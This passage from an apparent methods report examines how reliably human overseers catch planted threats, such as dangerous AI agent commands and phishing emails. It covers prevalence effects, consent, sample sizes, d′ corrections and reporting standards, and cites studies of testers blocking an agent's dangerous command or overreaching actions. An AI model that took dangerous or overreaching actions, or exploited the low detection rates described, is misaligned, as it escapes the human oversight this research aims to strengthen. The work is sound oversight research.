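The distortion matters less if the planting never stops. At an airport that always adds fictional threats, the higher prevalence is normal, so the measured rate reflects normal working conditions, provided the fictional threats resemble real ones. The measured rate is misleading when an employer plants threats for three months, stops, and assumes that detection will stay the same.

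The table assumes that overseers sense the true share of threats, but they may not if nobody tells them about the plants they missed. An experimenter can check whether planting raises detection by randomly assigning overseers to two planting rates, such as one in 200 and one in 1,000. If the group with more plants catches a clearly larger share of them, the detection rate measured in the other group is probably also higher than it would be without plants.

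Some employers may want to plant threats simply to raise the detection rate. In the table, going from no plants to one in 200 items adds about 97 false alarms per 10,000 items and catches 0.28 more real threats, or about 350 false alarms for each additional threat stopped. This is worthwhile if a missed threat does far more harm than a needless refusal, but the time spent on the plants is a further drawback.

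### Whether planting improves detection

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this in four experiments in which students searched displays for a rare letter. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. In one block, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In another, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among the 250, all containing a T, which raised the overall prevalence to 25%. After each answer on an extra display, a red circle revealed the T. Students found more of the Ts in the other 250 displays when the extra ones were included, and false alarms stayed very rare.

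The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In the second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When every plant contained the same letter, the students found that letter more often but did no better at finding the other. An employer who plants only file deletions could therefore see scores improve while overseers miss as many data leaks as before.

Eye-tracking in the third experiment suggests that this happened because plants taught students where to look rather than to search for longer. With plants, the share of targets that students never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, although they inspected no more items than before. They tended to look first at items resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often. However, slower "no" answers in the other experiments suggest that longer searching may sometimes contribute.

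The fourth experiment removed the feedback for some students, so plants looked like any other display. Detection of the more frequently planted letter still rose. Overall, it went from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other letter did not change significantly. Becker and colleagues conclude that plants work mainly by making a particular target seem more common, but they still recommend feedback because, without it, people who miss a plant do not learn that it was there.

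*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), an earlier experiment with less encouraging results, compared planting with double screening, in which two people examine every image and a third settles disagreements. In the planting condition, only one person initially examined each image, and the time saved was used for extra images, all containing a target. This raised prevalence from 4% to 44%, and participants knew why the images had been added. With letters as targets, there was weak evidence that planting gave a higher d′. With fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, planting raised detection, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and d′ was no better than with double screening.

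Becker and colleagues compared people with and without planted threats, while Chen and Howe tested whether one person with planted threats could outperform two without. Planting could help an individual and still be no better than adding a second person. Chen and Howe's conditions also combined the reviewers' answers differently. With planting, a suspicious image went to a second reviewer if the first rejected it, and either could confirm the alarm. That rule may have caused some of the extra false alarms.

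The difficulty of the targets probably explains much of the difference in false alarms. Suppose that planting lowers the criterion from 1 to 0.5.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy targets (d′ = 4) | 84% → 93% | 0.1% → 0.6% |
| Hard targets (d′ = 1.5) | 40% → 60% | 4% → 11% |

With easy targets, the change in false alarms is small enough to go unnoticed. False alarms in Becker and colleagues' study were too rare to calculate d′ or c, so the steady false-alarm rate does not rule out a lower criterion. The eye-tracking data, however, suggest that participants searched better. Planting threats among agent commands will probably cause few extra refusals if the threats are obvious once read, and many more if safe and dangerous commands look alike.

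Both experiments also used far more plants than most workplaces would accept. Plants made up a sixth of the displays in Becker and colleagues' first experiment and about two-fifths of the images in Chen and Howe's. Neither laboratory study shows whether one plant in 200 would help. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that did not. This research is closer to ordinary work, but the airports may have differed in other ways.

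### Warnings, consent and penalties

If everyone receives the same simulated phishing email at nine o'clock, somebody will soon warn the rest. Suppose 40% of staff would report the email unaided. If half the staff hear a warning before they open it, and all of them report it, the measured rate is 70%. Sending different emails at random times keeps most people's responses independent. Forbidding warnings would be a mistake, because in a real attack the employer wants people to warn each other. It is better to record the time of the first report or warning and give separate rates for people who opened the email before and after it.

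Overseers can agree to have threats planted in their work without knowing when it will happen. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them, and Chen and Howe told their participants about the plants because they expected that nobody could deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. Knowing about the planting may make people more alert, but if the planting is permanent, they will always work with that knowledge.

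A notice to staff should explain what kinds of planted threats to expect, who sees individual results and what the employer may do with them. Since employees cannot easily refuse their employer, it makes sense to negotiate these terms with staff representatives and to ask each person separately before using their data for research. In the company phishing experiment where employees were told only afterwards, they could at least withdraw their data. Planted threats also affect others, such as the security staff who respond to a false report, and these people or their managers need to agree too.

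Using the results to punish individuals requires far more plants than measuring a team does. Buser and colleagues calculated the *reliability* of screeners' scores, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. They cite guidelines that accept 0.7 for a first indication but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. In the first half-year of their data, reaching 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 required 93, 159 and 357 plants per screener. By the last half-year, most scores were close to the maximum, which made screeners harder to tell apart. Reaching 0.9 would then have taken 728 plants per screener, more than any of them saw.

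Reliability r changes with the number of plants according to the Spearman–Brown formula, where k is the new number divided by the old one:

new r = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Screeners at this airport saw an average of 345 planted threats per half-year, or about 58 a month. Starting from a reliability of 0.7 with 93 plants, the formula gives a monthly score a reliability of only about 0.59. If TSA screeners see plants at a similar rate, their monthly scores are an unreliable basis for sending anyone to remedial training.

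Suppose a screener who catches 85% of planted threats on average must score at least 80% each month. With 58 planted threats a month, this screener will miss the target by chance about 15% of the time, and the chance of missing it at least once in a year is about 86%. Judging the screener on a full year's results would make such a failure much less likely.

Penalties also change behaviour. If an employer penalises overseers only for missed plants, they can protect themselves by refusing more items, which raises the detection rate but stalls the agent's useful work. Employees who expect punishment for clicking on a fake email also have a reason not to report clicking on a real one, which the security team most needs to know about.

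## Choosing the sample size and reporting the results

Monthly scores for airport screeners are unreliable because each is based on a few dozen planted threats. Oversight experiments often have the same problem. A participant may judge hundreds of items but see only a handful of threats, and only decisions on threats count towards the detection rate.

### How many threats a study needs

If decisions are independent, estimating a miss rate M to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, takes about

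n = 1.96² × M(1 − M) / E²

decisions on threats. For a miss rate of 30% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or 323. Prevalence then determines how many items people must judge to produce those 323 decisions. The table assumes 10 seconds per item.

| Prevalence | Decisions in total | Hours of judging |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 646 | 1.8 |
| 34% | 950 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 3,230 | 9 |
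| 1% | 32,300 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 323,000 | 897 |

Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples all of these numbers. Comparing two conditions takes more data than estimating one rate. An experimenter needs about 355 threat decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40%, and about 1,375 for a rise from 30% to 35%.

Extra benign items do little to make d′ more precise either. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, gives a standard approximation for its variance:

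variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / [N_T × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N_B × φ(z(F))²]

N_T and N_B are the numbers of threats and benign items, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point. Suppose an overseer stops 80% of 50 threats and 10% of 4,950 benign items. Their d′ is 2.12, give or take 0.40, and nearly 99% of the variance in this estimate comes from the 50 threats. Miller found that intervals calculated this way are quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind, but not with fewer.

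### Why decisions are not independent

Someone who missed the last threat is more likely than average to miss the next one, because people differ in skill, caution and effort. A second decision by the same person therefore adds less information than a decision by someone new.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* shows how much precision can be lost when decisions are not independent. 141 students looked for a T among 24 similar letters. The T appeared in 27 of 270 displays in one block and 27 of 54 in another. Students found 40% of the targets at 10% prevalence and 58% at 50%. The standard error of the 40% figure was 1.8 percentage points. It would have been 0.8 points if all 3,807 decisions on targets in that block had been independent. The variance was therefore about five times as large as it would have been with independent decisions, so the estimate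 was about as precise as one from 740 independent decisions.

Statisticians call this ratio the design effect. When each person judges t threats,

design effect = 1 + (t − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With 27 targets each and a design effect of about 5.1, ρ comes to 0.16.

The study's main purpose was to predict who would do well when targets were rare. The best predictor was accuracy at 50% prevalence, which correlated at 0.67 with accuracy at 10%. Alone, it explained about 45% of the variation, and adding visual memory, vigilance, control of attention and introversion raised this to 52%. People who scored higher on most of these traits also took longer to answer "no", which suggests that the better searchers kept looking for longer. A short test with many threats can therefore help identify good overseers, although it will overstate how many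 rare threats they catch.

Apparent differences between people can also be due to luck. The same paper describes earlier work by Schwark and colleagues in which 3 of 40 people found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them. If forty people with the same 60% detection rate each saw only three targets, chance would produce almost the same split.

Decisions about the same threat are related too. *Something's different* found that the choice of stimulus accounted for 17% of the variation in detection accuracy and the participant for 19%. The browser game collected about 139,000 decisions on threats, which gives a margin of a quarter of a point by the simple formula. But those decisions concerned only 37 threats, which varied widely in difficulty. If detection rates vary between threats with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin for threats of that general kind is about five points,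 and adding players would not reduce it.

### Three ways to afford rare threats

Researchers can study rare threats by showing very few of them to each of many people or by having a few people work for a long time. The table compares these options at 1% prevalence, again for a 30% miss rate and a five-point margin, with ρ at 0.16.

| Threats per person | People needed | Time per person | Total hours |
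|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323 | 17 minutes | 90 |
| 5 | 106 | 1.4 hours | 147 |
| 27 | 62 | 7.5 hours | 465 |
| 65 | 56 | 18 hours | 1,010 |

One threat per person is the most efficient design for estimating a group's detection rate. Longer sessions save few participants. Even with unlimited time per person, the study would need about 52 people because it must average over differences between people. A study with five people and 65 threats each would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. But long sessions are the only direct way to measure fatigue, and they let researchers estimate d′ separately for each person.

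One threat per person is not enough for that, because each person's detection rate can only be 0% or 100%. The usual correction changes these to 25% and 75%. For someone with a false-alarm rate of 10%, d′ would then be either 0.6 or 2.0, depending on whether they detected that one threat.

Calculating one d′ from everybody's combined decisions avoids this difficulty, but it can understate people's skill when their criteria differ, because the calculation counts that difference as confusion between threats and benign items. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 2, one with a c of 1 and the other with a c of −1. The first stops 50% of threats and 2% of benign items, and the second stops 98% and 50%. Their combined rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.3.

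The remaining option is to test at several higher prevalences and extrapolate a fitted curve down to 1%. Showing 323 threats at each of 50%, 20% and 8% takes about 6,300 decisions, or 17.5 hours. Unlike the other two designs, this one also shows how quickly detection falls as threats become rarer, but its estimate at 1% is much less precise. If each measured rate has a margin of error of five points and detection falls linearly with the logarithm of prevalence, the margin at 1% is about 12 points. If the true relationship bends below 8%, the error could be much larger, and researchers could not detect it from the data.

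### What the interval around 13.6% covers

Anthropic showed each of its 1,053 testers one dangerous command, so the simple assumption of independent people is reasonable there. For a proportion P from n people, the Wilson interval at 95% confidence is

[P + z²/2n ± z√(P(1 − P)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z equal to 1.96. For the 143 testers who blocked the command, this runs from 11.6% to 15.8%. The more familiar formula, P ± 1.96√(P(1 − P)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but fails near 0% and 100%. If none of 20 people stopped a threat, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's runs from 0% to 16%.

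The interval describes how much the result would vary if Anthropic repeated the study exactly with new testers from the same source. It does not cover other threats, other instructions or work on a person's own project. The announcement does not give the number of different commands the testers saw. If there were ten, and their detection rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for dangerous commands in general would be more than six points instead of two. If there was only one, the study cannot show how detection varies between threats.

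The detection rate of about 5% after 50 or more prompts is harder to judge, because Anthropic does not report how many testers reached 50 prompts. If 100 did and five blocked the command, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2% to 11%.

### Modelling people and threats together

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect of a condition while allowing for differences between people and between items. *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model* points out that signal detection theory can take this form. For person i and item j, the model is

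z(chance that i stops j) = −k + aᵢ + bⱼ + (d′ + sᵢ) × Tⱼ

T is 1 for a threat and 0 for a benign item, a is the person's general readiness to object, s is how far their skill differs from the average, and b is how suspicious the item looks. Without a, s and b, the formula reduces to the basic theory, with k as the cut-off. The model estimates how widely a, s and b each vary and uses that spread to calculate the uncertainty of the averages.

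To study prevalence, the experimenter adds a term for the low-prevalence condition, which shows whether the cut-off moved, and a term for that condition's interaction with T, which shows whether d′ changed. When someone has seen only a few threats, the model pulls their estimated skill towards the group's average, so one lucky catch does not produce a very high estimate.

The model can separate differences between people from differences between threats only if each person judges several threats and several people judge each threat. With only five threats, the estimate of how much threats vary will be very rough, however many people take part. It is much better to use a few dozen threats and show each participant a random selection.

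### Rates of 0% and 100%

d′ cannot be computed for a perfect score without a correction, and there are several versions of that correction. For example, an overseer who stops all 4 threats and 6 of 96 benign items has a hit rate of 100%, so computing d′ requires a correction.

| Correction | Detection rate used | False-alarm rate used | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 to hits and false alarms, and 1 to each total | 90% | 6.7% | 2.8 |
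| Count 4 hits as 3.5, and change nothing else | 87.5% | 6.25% | 2.7 |
| Count 4 hits as 3.9999, and change nothing else | 99.9975% | 6.25% | 5.6 |

The top row uses the log-linear rule. The row below it uses the 1/(2N) rule, which replaces a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0% with 1/(2N). N is the number of threats for detection rates and the number of benign items for false-alarm rates. Miller included the 3.9999 version to show how much an arbitrary choice can matter.

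Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two common rules in simulated experiments. The log-linear rule was generally less biased and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could underestimate or overestimate it. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, describe such corrections as arbitrary and compare a range of them. Researchers should therefore name the rule they used and report how many people's scores needed it.

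Excluding everyone with a perfect score can make the average d′ too low. Miller calculated that if overseers with a true d′ of 2.5 each judged eight threats and eight benign items, this exclusion would give an average d′ of 1.9. With 64 of each, all three methods he tested gave about 2.6.

The correction can also create a false effect of prevalence. If each participant judges 300 items and catches every threat, the log-linear rule changes the hit rate from 100% to 87.5% at 1% prevalence (3 threats) and to 99.2% at 20% prevalence (60 threats). With equal false-alarm rates, d′ then appears 1.25 lower at 1% prevalence than at 20%.

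The bias can also go the other way. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments comparing two equally skilled groups. Each person in one group judged 20 threats and 20 benign items, while each person in the other judged 80 of both. The group with fewer trials seemed significantly better in 8.8% of the experiments, although chance should produce that result in only 2.5%. Experimenters can avoid the problem by comparing equal numbers of threats, for example by calculating the high-prevalence d′ from a random subset. Confidence ratings also help, as Hautus notes, because they provide several cut-offs and few people score 0% or 100% at all of them.

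### Deciding whom to exclude

Researchers who recruit online often remove people who fail an attention check. In an oversight study, this can remove the behaviour the study is meant to measure. Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues (2021) make this argument about phishing research in *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study*. They recruited 600 people, half from Amazon Mechanical Turk and half from Prolific, to classify 14 emails, seven of them phishing. As an attention check, the survey included a question whose long text ended with an instruction to choose a particular answer.

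On Prolific, 122 of 299 people gave honest answers elsewhere but missed that instruction. Matsuura and colleagues argue that such people are likely to fall for phishing, so a study that excludes them loses part of the population it should describe. On Mechanical Turk, the people who missed the instruction differed significantly from attentive participants in how well they detected phishing. On Prolific, the two groups did not differ significantly in detecting phishing (p = 0.257), but they did differ in recognising genuine emails.

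In a hypothetical experiment, 180 careful participants stop 40% of threats and 120 careless ones stop 10%, so the overall detection rate is 28%. Excluding the careless participants raises it to 40%. If real overseers include the same proportion of careless people, 28% is the better estimate of their detection rate.

Some careless answers are still worthless. Matsuura and colleagues classed 122 of their Mechanical Turk participants as dishonest because they finished in under three minutes or gave an invalid written answer. Many of them called every email phishing, which gave them a high detection rate. Someone who rushes through a survey for the payment has no reason to keep an agent working, so refusing everything in the survey is weak evidence of what they would do at work.

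Excluding people is safer when the reason is unrelated to how they judge items, such as automated responses, repeat participation or a display that failed to load. Excluding only one kind of extreme behaviour can distort the result. For its graph of misses over the course of a game, scalex.dev removed players who blocked everything. That is reasonable for studying change over time, because those players never miss, but it would change an average detection rate. If 5% of players blocked everything, removing them would lower the average from 66% to about 64%. Also removing the 7% who approved everything would raise it to about 69%. Researchers should fix their exclusion rules before they see the results, and report the rates with and without the excluded participants.

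### Carrying a result to another prevalence

A designer who has tested people at a high prevalence may want to know how many threats they would stop at a lower one. If d′ and the relative costs of the two errors stay the same, the formula for the best criterion gives the change in c when prevalence goes from p₁ to p₂:

change in c = w × {ln[(1 − p₂)/p₂] − ln[(1 − p₁)/p₁]} / d′

Here w is the fraction of the ideal shift that people make, and it varies widely between studies. Fleck and Mitroff's participants shifted by up to three-quarters of the ideal amount. The average rates in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* imply a w of a little over half. Evans and colleagues' radiologists shifted about 15% as far as the formula predicts, though their setting changed as well as the prevalence.

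In Yan's experiment, people who ruled on every action of a simulated assistant had a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.66 at 39% prevalence. If prevalence fell to 1%, the ideal change in c would be (4.60 − 0.45) / 1.81, or about 2.3. The last column shows the results if people also approved a random fifth of items without reading them.

| Fraction of the ideal shift | Detection rate at 1% | False-alarm rate at 1% | Detection rate if a fifth of items go unread |
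|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 46% | 2.8% | 37% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 75% | 7% | 0.05% | 6% |

Reporting only the middle row's 18% would give a false impression of precision. The defensible projection is a range from 6% to 46%, and even that leaves out the sampling error in Yan's rates, which come from 34 people and seven overreaching actions.

A small test at low prevalence can narrow the range. Judging 1,000 benign items at 10 seconds each would take under three hours, and should produce about 28 false alarms if the top row is right or about three if the middle row is. The result would help to show which row is closer. The test would need to include some threats to show whether d′ had fallen too.

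Caruso and colleagues could not include many comparisons in their pooled analysis because of poor reporting, and they recommend that researchers make trial-level accuracy data available. Other researchers can recalculate most of the quantities above from a file with one row per decision that records the person, the item, its position, the answer and the response time.

### What to report

| Feature | What to report | Why readers need it |
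|---|---|---|
| Sample | Numbers of people, different threats, and decisions on threats and benign items | To calculate intervals that allow for related decisions |
| Prevalence | The share of threats overall and by type, in practice and in the main session | To judge how far the result applies where threats are rarer |
| Time limits | Limits per item and per session, with response times | To tell whether people had time to read |
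| Instructions | The exact wording, including any mention of threats | To tell whether the study measured habit or ability |
| Feedback | What people learned about their decisions, and when | To judge whether they could work out the prevalence |
| Payoffs | Points, pay, penalties and delays for each outcome | To compare people's criterion with the best one |
| False alarms | The rate, with counts and any correction for 0% or 100% | To separate skill from caution |
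| Threat difficulty | The items themselves, or examples, with a detection rate for each | To tell whether easy threats raised the average |
| Exclusions | The rules, when the researchers set them, and results with and without those people | To see whether removing careless participants changed the answer |
| Funding | Who paid, who chose the threats, and whether any of them sells a product in the comparison | To know who had an interest in a high or low rate |
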